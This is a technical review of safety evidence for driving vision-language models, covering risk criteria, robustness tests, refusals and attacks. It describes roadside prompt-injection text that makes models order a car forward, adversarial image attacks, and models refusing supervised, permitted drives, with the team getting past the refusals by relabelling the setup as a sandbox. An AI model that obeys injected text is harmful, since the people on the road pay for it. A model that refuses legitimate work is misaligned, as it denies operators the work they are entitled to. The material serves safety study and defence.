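A fleet might kill half as many people per mile as human drivers do, but occasionally drive at full speed into a fire engine parked across its lane in daylight. It would be better than the average driver but worse than a careful one, who would have seen the fire engine and braked. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on what the manufacturer knew and could have done. The lower death rate would be a poor defence if the manufacturer had a remedy and did not install it.

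The case for the average driver is that waiting costs lives. If the fleet really halves the number of deaths, every year spent on removing its last strange mistakes leaves people on the road with more dangerous drivers. Engineers can also calculate this criterion, which they call a positive risk balance. Werling and colleagues require

k × (injury rate with the system) < (injury rate of human drivers)

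where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The inequality has to hold separately for light, severe and fatal injuries, so a drop in bruises can't make up for additional deaths. They exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

The average, however, is an easy standard to beat. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41 per cent of fatal US crashes, distraction to 10 per cent and fatigue to 2.5 per cent. Because a computer cannot be drunk, it could beat the average while making errors that no attentive person would make. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, removing only the alcohol-related share would lower the 2025 death rate from 1.10 to about 0.65 and raise the failure-free distance to roughly 460 million miles. The national average also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. An overall total can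 also hide a shift in risk from the people in the car to pedestrians.

Comparing the system with a careful driver avoids these problems and matches how people judge a crash, which is by asking whether the driver should have prevented it. Engineers can also make this comparison one scenario at a time before release. But nobody keeps accident statistics for careful drivers, so someone has to decide how quickly such a driver notices a hazard and how hard they brake. A small change in the assumed reaction time can change whether a crash counts as avoidable.

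Absence of unreasonable risk is the most flexible criterion and the hardest to define precisely. ISO 26262 states no overall limit on risk. Werling and colleagues reconstruct one from its tables and find it close to an older rule of thumb, which allows a new technology to raise the natural death rate of the healthiest age group by at most 5%. For someone who drives 400 hours a year, that comes to 2.5 deaths in 100 million hours. Werling and colleagues object that the limit is the same on safe and dangerous roads, and that it applies to each hazard separately, so many acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one.

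Average risk alone is an inadequate standard for a generative planner, because the planner may handle ordinary traffic well but fail in ways that people don't, and the average would hide those failures. A manufacturer can require both a positive risk balance and that the planner avoid crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

### Calculating the risk from the parts

Werling and colleagues try to get around the mileage argument by calculating the risk of the whole car from measurements of its parts. BMW used their method to gain approval for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The figures in the paper are illustrative.

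The work begins with a list of hazard scenarios. In one, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped halfway between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake. For each such scenario, the engineers calculate

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has happened. In the example, a car meets the partly blocked lane once in 50 hours. If it never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision, and one collision in ten would be fatal, which makes 0.002 fatal crashes an hour. If the engineers allow this scenario one fatal crash in a billion hours, the car may fail to react in only 1 of 2 million encounters.

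Some scenarios lead to a different decision. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead is so rare that the engineers accept the risk. In another example, they drop automatic lane changes from the product because the sensors seem unlikely to achieve the required failure rate.

Staging 2 million encounters with a blocked lane is out of the question, so the design spreads the task over three channels. One uses a camera, one radar and one lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the car brakes if at least two of them call for it. Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters the channels miss an obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate each failure probability as

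p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The added 1 keeps a channel with no misses from counting as perfect. The results are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the car fails to brake if two or more channels miss at once:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, the team would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters, a hundred times as many. These are average estimates, which are less strict than the 95 per cent limit. That limit would be 3 in 1,000 for the best channel.

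In reality, a channel may also detect the obstacle too late. The engineers therefore measure how the detection distance varies with speed, the angle of the obstacle and other factors, and feed the results into a simulation of 100,000 random encounters. In the example, the simulated system caused 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, seven times the assumed human rate. The engineers traced most of the risk to the car's speed, so they limited how much faster it may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

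The reduction in test encounters depends mainly on the channels failing independently, and they may not. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. If both missed the same obstacle for a shared reason in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the rate of these misses alone would be nine times the calculated failure probability. The 1,000 test encounters cannot rule this out, because even if they included no double misses, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the double-miss rate would be 3 in 1,000. Engineers can make independence more plausible by using different kinds of sensor, training each channel on separate data and modelling every known shared cause. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining dependence is hard to estimate from so few failures.

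The method also requires that the test encounters resemble those on the road and that the developers not see the validation data, since they may otherwise tune the system to it. The list of scenarios must be complete enough, which no known procedure can guarantee. BMW therefore monitors its cars in service and can switch the system off on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster. The calculation does not cover programming errors, which the development practices of ISO 26262 have to keep rare.

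A VLA that turns camera images directly into a path has no separate channels whose failure probabilities an engineer could multiply. Running three copies would not help, because they would have the same flaws. The method suits a car in which the VLA proposes a path and independent channels can overrule it. In BMW's similar design, a separate part of the system handles comfortable driving, and the three channels step in when that part does not react enough.

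### What a software update does to the evidence

All the calculations so far assume that the car stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion but notes that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict position that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles.

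Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. Their method gives it partial credit. In their example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that it fails in at most 1 of 10,000 scenarios in either season, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 of 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident of this, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise the figure to about 89.9 per cent. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

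The software does not change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. The 90 per cent figure would be hard to justify for an update. Weather and traffic data can support it for a change of season, since difficult scenarios made up 14 per cent of the winter driving and 9 per cent of the summer driving. There is no comparable support for a retrained model, because training can change millions of parameters at once, and engineers cannot identify which behaviour stayed the same, as they often can after a small change to ordinary code. A new version with a higher average score may still be worse than the old one at one kind of junction.

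Carmakers can avoid repeating some test drives by recording the raw sensor data. BMW's engineers run each new software version on these recordings and measure how early it detects the obstacle. This works for perception because the software's output doesn't change where the obstacle was. It works less well for a planner, because the new version might have steered differently, and the recording doesn't contain what the camera would then have captured.

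The time between updates limits how much evidence a company can gather on each version. XPENG scheduled a new version of VLA 2.0 for September, six months after the first. If each car drove 10,000 miles a year, 55,000 cars would take those six months to cover 275 million miles, and the result would apply to a version that the company was already replacing.

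## How does it fail when nobody attacks it?

Two components that fail equally often can need different safeguards if they fail in different ways. A time limit helps when a planner responds too late. If the planner overlooks a pedestrian, only another sensor or program can catch the error. Language and vision-language models have shown both faults in experiments without any attack. They have also changed their output after harmless changes in wording, refused legitimate requests and acted on situations that had already passed.

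### Answers without visual evidence

A VLM computes the probability of each token in its answer from the image and the text together, but the text alone often favours one answer. If a question asks where the car is about to go, "going straight" is usually correct, and a model can learn this from its training data without using the images. When fog or dirt on the lens hides the scene, the model relies more on such patterns. It still produces a fluent answer, because generating text doesn't require a minimum amount of visual evidence.

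Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, measured this with the DriveBench benchmark. It has 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 questions about what surrounds the car, what other road users will do and how the car should respond. Twelve models answered the questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of image damage ranging from snow to a dead camera, and with no image at all. The models scored about as well without images as with clean ones.

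Xie and colleagues attribute much of this apparent resilience to the data and the scoring. In the driving dataset they started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's next movement, so a program could reach that score by always giving this answer. They rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark. Common scoring methods also reward answers that resemble the reference text, as plausible inventions often do. The models acknowledged damage to an image only when asked about it directly, so a simple safeguard might be to ask the model about image quality at regular intervals.

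The models in DriveBench are now old. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of five newer ones. It covers only models with at most about 10 billion parameters, because larger ones would be too slow and costly for a car. The test added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches to the images. The table shows the results for glare on 1,117 questions that require counting, locating and comparing objects. The confidence gap is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

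| Model | Correct, clean image | Correct, glare | Confidence gap, clean image | Confidence gap, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 points | 63.4 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 points | 63.3 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 points | 40.4 points |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (trained for driving) | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 points | 22.0 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (trained for driving) | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 points | 21.9 points |

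Qwen3.5-9B gave almost a third fewer correct answers in glare than on clean images. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence did not fall, and was about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent in glare.

The drop in accuracy also shows that most of these models do use the image, which DriveBench had left in doubt. How much they use it depends on the question. No model lost more than about two percentage points under any kind of image damage on a second set of questions, taken from French driving theory tests. Those questions also draw on general driving knowledge, which doesn't depend on the image.

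Mammen and colleagues then checked whether an uncertainty score could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On their scale, 100 means perfect separation and 50 is no better than chance. On the object questions, LLaVA-OneVision fell from 64.7 on clean images to 52.1 in glare, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 51.7 even on clean images. With results like these, a rule that slows the car when confidence falls below a threshold would be of little use.

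Training can partly correct this weakness. In the driving track of a 2025 competition, described in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), robustness to damaged images most clearly separated the five winning teams. The most stable entries came from teams that trained on both damaged images and worked examples of reasoning. Fixes that don't retrain the model look less dependable. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that strengthens the parts of the image a model already attends to. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's score on the object questions with clean images by 8.0 percentage points, but lowered its score on questions about distances and headings by 4.1 points.

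### From a damaged image to a wrong path

A wrong answer about a scene matters less if the planned path is still good, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined the path itself in *Lost in Fog*. The two NVIDIA researchers tested their company's Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA, on 1,996 recorded drives. The model plans 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation. They ran it on clean images and again with artificial noise, fog, darkness or excess brightness.

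On clean images, the model's planned points were on average 2.00 metres from where the human driver went. Continuing straight ahead at constant speed gave an average error of 6.32 metres. Dense fog raised the model's error to 2.09 metres, and the heaviest noise raised it to 2.30 metres. Both increases look mild.

The average doesn't show how much individual plans changed. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6 per cent of them moved by more than 5 metres from the plan for the clean image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that this is enough to leave the lane by more than one lane's width at motorway speed, but their measure doesn't support that. It is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points, so a path displaced by 63 centimetres at every point scores just over 5 metres. The shift can also be along the road, in which case the car only arrives a little earlier or later. A sideways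 shift of 63 centimetres could still matter beside a cyclist.

Error rose most in scenes where the right action depends on a single visual cue. Car-following had the lowest error on clean images, 1.75 metres, but heavy noise raised it by up to 0.34 metres. For stop signals, the increase reached 0.36 metres. In one case, the model first explained that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. With noise added, it said just as confidently that it was continuing in its lane because nothing needed attention. These results come from recorded drives, in which a bad path does not affect the next image, so the test cannot show whether the model would have recovered or drifted further.

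Older driving networks that don't use language have trouble with bad images too, and sometimes more. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds on 250 scenes with 5,689 frames. Motion blur raised the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.13 to 1.18 per cent for UniAD, which has no language model, and from 0.29 to 0.38 per cent for DriveVLM, which has one. DriveVLM also had the lower collision rate in snow, fog, rain and excess brightness, but not in darkness. The team had to rebuild DriveVLM from its published description, so the original may behave differently.

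Extra sensors helped more than the language model did. In fog, the team's own system had an average path error of 0.62 metres with cameras alone and 0.41 metres with lidar and radar added. The team had also degraded the lidar data, so the gain does not come from giving the system one perfect sensor.

### Sensitivity to wording

A driving VLM also receives text, such as its standing instructions. Because each token depends on those before it, a small change early in the text can affect everything that follows. Liao and colleagues tested this by altering the text but not the images. The table gives the average path error in metres.

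| Change to the text | DriveVLM | RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | RoboDriveVLM, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Wrong characters | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Missing words | 0.80 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| An added command from the driver | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Added conversation from the cabin | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

DriveVLM and RoboDriveVLM have opposite weaknesses. DriveVLM reasons in writing over several rounds before it plans, and Liao and colleagues suspect that misreadings in early rounds accumulate in later ones. RoboDriveVLM uses one short prompt, so a single missing word can change its meaning. Brief extra training on 32 test samples cut RoboDriveVLM's error with missing words from 1.35 to 0.67 metres, still well above the 0.39 metres for intact text.

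Another system, OpenEMMA, responded to cabin conversation in a way that the usual scores conceal. For 2,919 of the 5,689 frames it produced no usable path at all. Its average path error nevertheless rose only from 0.95 to 1.06 metres, because the usual calculation leaves out every frame without a path. Liao and colleagues correct for this with

score = (error with changed text / error with original text) × (1 + share of frames without a path)

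which makes OpenEMMA about 1.67 times as bad as before. Even that seems lenient for a car that has no plan half the time.

Engineers can prevent some of these failures with a checksum. Standing instructions never change while the car is moving, so a checksum can reveal a wrong character or a missing word before the model receives the text. It can't catch errors in transcribed speech, because nobody knows in advance what the driver will say. In the York and Jaguar Land Rover experiment with Talk2Drive, the speech recogniser got between 9 and 17 per cent of words wrong on average, depending on the run, even though the speaker used a noise-cancelling microphone.

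A language model can also hide such a loss by filling in the missing words. When the speaker said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser passed only "down and move" to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which still correctly ordered a change to the right lane. Claude Opus 4.5 ordered the left lane change from empty text after the same spoken sentence. In both runs the model supplied a direction missing from the transcript, much as the models in DriveBench answered questions about missing images.

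### Late and irregular answers

An LLM takes time to generate each token, so its response time depends on how much it writes. A model that reasons before it answers may write a few dozen tokens for one request and thousands for the next, and only some of them appear in the reply. If the model runs in a data centre, the network connection and the load on the servers add delays that the carmaker doesn't control.

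Feakins and colleagues measured the whole chain from speech to command. They gave each of the four models the same 30 commands, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking, and the models kept no memory of earlier runs. The program Whisper transcribed each command, and the LLM then picked one of several prepared scripts, such as a lane change or a stop. The team compared this choice with the keyword rule's choice. The table also shows how far a car travels in the measured time at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

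| Model | Average time | Distance | Longest time | Distance | Same choice as the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 55 m | 4.62 s | 138 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 93 m | 4.55 s | 136 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 110 m | 5.24 s | 157 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (LLM alone) | 525 m | 105.07 s | 3,152 m | 19 of 30 |

The team also started a test of the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it took too long to respond.

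GPT-3.5 Turbo was fastest on average, but its slowest answer took longer than GPT-5.2's slowest, so GPT-5.2 would be the better choice of the two for a function with a deadline. A faster LLM would not solve the problem by itself, because transcription took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average. A car at motorway speed travels 36 to 49 metres in that time.

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models with built-in reasoning are entirely unsuitable for this kind of control. Their measurements support that conclusion for the remote models they used, but a short reasoning step on a computer in the car could be suitable. They present the experiment as proof that these failures exist and make no claim about how often they occur. Thirty commands per model are too few to estimate that frequency, and the longest times in the table are not upper limits. Agreement with the keyword rule also doesn't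 measure correctness, since the rule responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change.

### A language model at the wheel of a real car

Talk2Drive ran on a laptop, where a late answer had no consequences. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla in an empty car park. The models were current in September 2026 and had probably received no special training for driving. They had to follow a 127-metre course between cones, with one left turn and two right turns, then stop in a marked area.

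Each model controlled the car through three tools. One returned camera images, the speed and the steering angle. Another set a direction, a steering strength, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second (12.6 km/h) and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The third applied the brakes. The car kept moving while the model worked on its next command, and it braked when a command ran out. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and ended any attempt in which the car left the course or was about to hit something.

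Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and after each failure the team asked it what had gone wrong. The table shows how much of the course each attempt covered and the median time between a model's motion command and the tool call before it.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
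| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finishing area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. A person would need well under a minute. It drove 134.7 metres, slightly more than the length of the course. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts.

Eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a diagonal row of cones the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol treated green cones as the left edge and red ones as the right, although the colours had no meaning. The cones were clearly visible in the images, so the models misinterpreted good input.

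Other attempts failed because the car kept moving after the model's last image. A language model works only from the text and images it has received, which don't show how far the car has moved since then. The car had typically moved about 4 metres between taking an image and accepting the GPT-6 Astra command based on it. In one attempt, Grok 4.6 sent its last command 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in that time. It would have covered 60 metres at the speed cap of 3.5 metres per second, and about 500 at motorway speed.

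Models could avoid stopping by replacing a command before it ran out. Stopping also made steering slower, since the wheels took 4.0 seconds to reach most of the requested angle from a standstill and only 1.9 seconds in a rolling car. The models often diagnosed their mistakes accurately, but that didn't always change how they drove. After its second attempt, Grok 4.6 wrote that it should replace commands before they ran out, and it announced short overlapping moves for the third, but each new command still came after the previous one had expired. GPT-6 Astra's diagnosis did change its driving. On its second attempt, it drove more slowly and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13.

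Feakins and colleagues also point out that an LLM that plans repeatedly may not treat one moment as the continuation of the last, and that existing standards do not tell engineers what to do about it. Question-and-answer benchmarks are poorly suited to finding this fault. DriveBench, for example, left out questions that depend heavily on earlier frames, because a single image does not contain the answer.

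GPT-6 Astra's result is progress for general-purpose models. It connected camera images, steering and the car's response well enough to finish, and it learned from one failure without retraining. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, never passed the first corner, although it ran in the same application and typically responded almost as quickly.

The car park test is no evidence that the models would be safe on roads. There was no traffic, there were no pedestrians, and the model didn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. The car moved at walking pace, so a person could stop it at any moment. Each model also had only one independent trial. GPT-6 Astra failed once and succeeded once, which is too little data to show whether it would usually finish. To meet a limit of one hazardous event per million kilometres, it would have to average about 8 million runs of the course between hazardous events.

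Some conditions also made the task harder than it needed to be. The Corolla's tightest turn had a radius of about 16 metres, and the car sometimes went faster than the model had requested. The instructions gave about 60 seconds as the time for a right-angle turn at full steering and one metre per second, but the true figure was closer to 25. However, Ramabadran and colleagues had repeatedly revised the controls to suit the models. In an earlier version, the models drew a path for the car to follow, and the car once moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning. The software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer at the start of the path.

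### When the model refuses

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse driving commands, because moving a two-tonne machine can look dangerous. Whether it refuses depends on the wording and on the situation the input suggests, so it may decline a harmless request or one that safety requires. In the York test, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop the car. Feakins and colleagues list both refusal and excessive delay as hazardous failures. Either can keep a moving car from stopping in time.

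Ramabadran and colleagues found a more persistent version of this problem while developing DrivingBench. GPT-6 Astra sometimes drove when the instructions explicitly said it was controlling a real Toyota. It consistently refused when a data field returned by the camera tool identified the other end of the connection as a vehicle and the instructions told the model to trust that field. GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same instructions and tools.

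To reassure GPT-6 Astra, the team explained that a licensed driver was ready to brake and that more than ten supervised runs had already taken place, but the model then refused earlier, before using any tool. It also never drove in the 16 conversations where it was ordered to stop deliberating and only use the tools. In 12 of them it refused before the starting signal, and in others it said it was ready and then refused when the signal came. Calling the task a simulation got some models to start, but they stopped once they concluded from the camera images that the car was real.

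Every model drove on every attempt only after the team said less about the stakes. The team removed the field that identified a vehicle, put the word "sandbox" in the connection's name and described only the actions required. It did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Before the changes, GPT-6 Astra had declined a supervised drive in an empty car park, although in another evaluation the team cites, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm.

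A carmaker could hardly adopt this solution. It would want the model to take into account that it is controlling a real car with people in it, because that is a reason for care. The carmaker would also have to retest for refusals whenever it changed an instruction or the format of a sensor message, since adding a single field was enough to cause a refusal.

### Do models trained for driving avoid these faults?

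Makers of driving VLAs can fairly reply that much of this evidence comes from general-purpose chat models in distant data centres, which they do not intend to use for steering. A model trained for driving, with a planner that outputs coordinates, should avoid several of these failures by design.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* convincingly addresses refusals and missing paths. Its planner always produces 50 points, so it cannot answer with an apology or an unreadable sentence, though the points may still be wrong. The planner also runs a fixed ten steps, so its share of the computing time is predictable. Each request gives the model a series of past images and the car's recent path, which supply much of the continuity that the models in DrivingBench lacked, provided the images are still recent when the answer arrives.

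The Qwen Team also acknowledges that training on questions and answers alone can produce fluent descriptions with imprecise positions. It therefore trained the model to mark objects and drivable surfaces on a three-dimensional map, which engineers can compare with the real scene. The comparison reveals some perception errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner uses the map correctly.

Models trained for driving have mixed results on damaged images. In the test by Mammen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest accuracy on the object questions and lost 4.9 percentage points in glare, compared with 12.6 for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. It came last on the driving theory questions, with 45.5 per cent. Answering questions is a side task for Alpamayo, so its planning may be better than these scores suggest. But the changed plans in *Lost in Fog* came from a driving VLA, so training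 for driving does not remove the problem.

The published latency is the weakest part of the reply. In tests by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. Its planned path covers only 6.4 seconds, so the car would have passed the end of the path before the plan was ready. The model spends part of this time writing its explanation. Suppressing the text shortens the computation but raised the average path error on clean images from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. These figures come from a research set-up and do not describe a production car. XPENG's customers already drive with a VLA, which could not steer with such delays. Carmakers reach shorter times with smaller or simplified models, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj consider the robustness of those models an open question.

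Closed-loop tests, in which the planned path moves the car and so determines the next image, would show whether errors build up. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite a 12 per cent improvement in planning for Alpamayo R1 in difficult closed-loop scenarios, but a relative improvement doesn't show how often the model still fails. The Qwen Team claims only "promising potential" for its model in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. The model's strongest result is 90.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark the team classes as only partly closed-loop. The last stage of training used other scenes but rewarded the planner for raising this same score and the human ratings used in the Waymo benchmark. The planner may therefore have learned what the benchmarks reward, which overlaps with safe driving but is not identical to it.

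## How can it be attacked or misused?

A model that rarely fails by chance may still fail whenever an attacker wants it to. The sample requirement for the spoken lane change allows 1 wrong direction in 10,000 requests, and testers measure that rate on ordinary requests. That rate doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the input. If text beside a road misleads a planner in 80 per cent of encounters, and 1,000 cars with that planner pass each day, there will be 800 wrong outputs a day at the same spot.

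### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering, was published in 2021 and requires a threat analysis. Engineers first list what is worth protecting, such as the correctness of the planned path or the privacy of cabin recordings. They describe the harm an attacker could cause by interfering with each item and rate it from negligible to severe for safety, money, the operation of the car and privacy. Then they trace the steps an attacker would have to take and rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high. The two ratings are combined into a risk value from 1 to 5. The company must then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (with an insurer, for example) or accept it.

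An ASIL has no feasibility rating, because nobody plans a malfunction.

Misleading text beside a pedestrian crossing could cause a car's driving model to drive on instead of stopping. The asset to protect is the planned path. The car could hit someone, so the safety impact is rated severe. The attack has four steps: the attacker puts the text where the camera will see it, the model reads it, the model's output changes, and neither the driver nor another part of the car intervenes.

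One common method rates attack feasibility on five factors. The entries below are based on the attackers assumed in two studies of misleading text, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) and *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Factor | What the roadside attack requires |
|---|---|
| Time | Preparation in advance, then a short visit to the site |
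| Expertise | Working knowledge of language models, but none of car electronics |
| Knowledge of the target | The model's task and standing instructions in one study, only its name in the other |
| Opportunity | A place in view of the camera, with no contact with the car |
| Equipment | A computer, access to similar models and a printer |

All five factors point to high feasibility. If the harm is severe, the risk value is 5 unless the fourth step is much harder than the first three. A carmaker could avoid the risk by not letting a model that reads text influence the vehicle's path, or reduce it with the defences below. The rating has to be revised as attacks become public, because a published method reduces the expertise the next attacker needs.

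### Text that the model takes for an instruction

A VLM processes the tokens from its camera images together with those from its written instructions. It can also read text in images, which a driving model needs to do for road signs. Nothing in the tokens reliably distinguishes a road authority's sign from one put up by a stranger. An attacker can use this for prompt injection, placing instructions in the model's input so that it follows them instead of its operator's.

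Burbano and colleagues tested this with DriveLM, a program that asks a VLM a series of questions about a road scene and ends with a driving command. They inserted misleading text into photographs of real streets. On photographs they had not used to design the attack, GPT-4o gave the command the attacker wanted in 81.9 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent without the text. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, did so in 51.3 per cent of cases with the text and 33.1 per cent without it, so more than half of its apparent failures under attack could be mistakes it would have made anyway.

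The team then printed the text and tested it with a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle stood directly ahead, so the right command was to stop. They photographed the scene with the robot's camera in varied lighting and positions, and counted how often the model's command was to drive forward.

| Model | No attack | Text on the vehicle ahead | Text beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
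| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one answer, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still ordered the robot forward because it took the text to mean that the way was safe. Its perception was correct, so a better camera would not have helped. The attack also worked without elaborate design. In one comparison on DriveLM, plain black-and-white text succeeded in 66 per cent of cases, against 84 per cent for text whose colours the team had also optimised.

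Ling and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who cannot query the system and doesn't know what its user has asked. They tested ten models in two simulators and six on an unmanned ground vehicle that had to navigate offices, a building and an outdoor road. On the vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They counted any response containing the attacker's target word as a success, so a response that merely mentioned the text would count too. This matters less in the navigation test, because they instructed the model to answer with one of six actions.

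The same experiments show how quickly the attack weakens when the text is hard to read. The table gives success rates on the vehicle.

| Model | 1 m away | 3 m away | 5 m away | Viewed straight on | Viewed from 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint. That claim holds up to about 20 degrees but not at 60. Distance also weakens the attack because it shrinks the text in the image. In their outdoor simulator, the attack on GPT-4o worked in 84 per cent of cases when the object carrying the text filled 5 per cent of the image, and in 8 per cent of cases when it filled 3 per cent.

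A rough calculation shows what this would mean on a road. At a distance of d metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a 16:9 image covers an area 2d metres wide and 1.125d metres high. Five per cent of that is

0.05 × 2d × 1.125d ≈ 0.11 d²

or about 45 square metres at a distance of 20 metres, the size of a large billboard. At 5 metres it is less than 3 square metres. Slow traffic is therefore more exposed than a motorway. The estimate only holds for these models, all of them from 2024, and this kind of camera. Newer models may read smaller text, and many cars have an additional camera with a narrower view.

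Telling the model to treat text in the scene as information, not instructions, is a difficult defence to use in a car, because the car has to obey some of that text, such as road signs. Burbano and colleagues also consider accepting instructions only from authenticated sources. That works in a household with a few known members, but a car must follow a roadworks flagger it has never encountered.

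Ling and colleagues tested four defences. Two were written instructions, one to ignore all text in the surroundings and one to ignore only irrelevant or harmful text. The other two masked text in the image before the model received it, either all of it or only certain keywords. All four reduced the attacks' success rate. Masking all text worked best, but it also removed the road signs. The selective versions kept the signs but let more attacks through, because misleading text doesn't always contain a suspicious word.

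Maps and other sensors can check the result without relying on text. A map can confirm a permanent stop sign but not a detour set up that morning. In the CHAI robot test, radar would have detected the vehicle ahead regardless of the text, and a separate emergency brake could have stopped the robot. Burbano and colleagues did not test any defence, and the four that Ling and colleagues tried all work on the text or the image, so the benefit of such a cross-check in these scenes remains unmeasured.

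### Altered images

Readable text is conspicuous. An adversarial image instead contains small changes to the pixels, which the attacker computes so that the model misinterprets the scene. If x is the original image and δ the change, the model receives

x + δ, where no pixel in δ exceeds a limit ε

In both studies described here, ε was 0.1, or a tenth of the full brightness range. To find δ, the attacker repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction makes the wrong interpretation more likely. This is easiest with access to the model's parameters. Without that access, the attacker can compute δ on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

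*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attack is more effective when the attacker has the target model's parameters. An attack computed with DriveLM's own parameters lowered its score on driving questions from 56.6 to 39.6, while one computed on another driving model lowered it only to 49.1. A carmaker that keeps its model's parameters secret therefore weakens the attack but does not prevent it.

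Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on a physical test vehicle driven by Dolphins, a VLM for driving. The vehicle was told to go straight, but it left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the attack and in none of 10 without it. It warned and braked within half a second in only 2 of those 7 runs. However, the team added the noise directly to the camera's data inside the system. A real attacker would first have to break into the car's electronics or tamper with the camera, and someone with that much access may be able to send false steering commands without involving the model. Cryptographic authentication of the camera data would stop changes made between the camera and the computer, but not changes to the scene in front of the lens.

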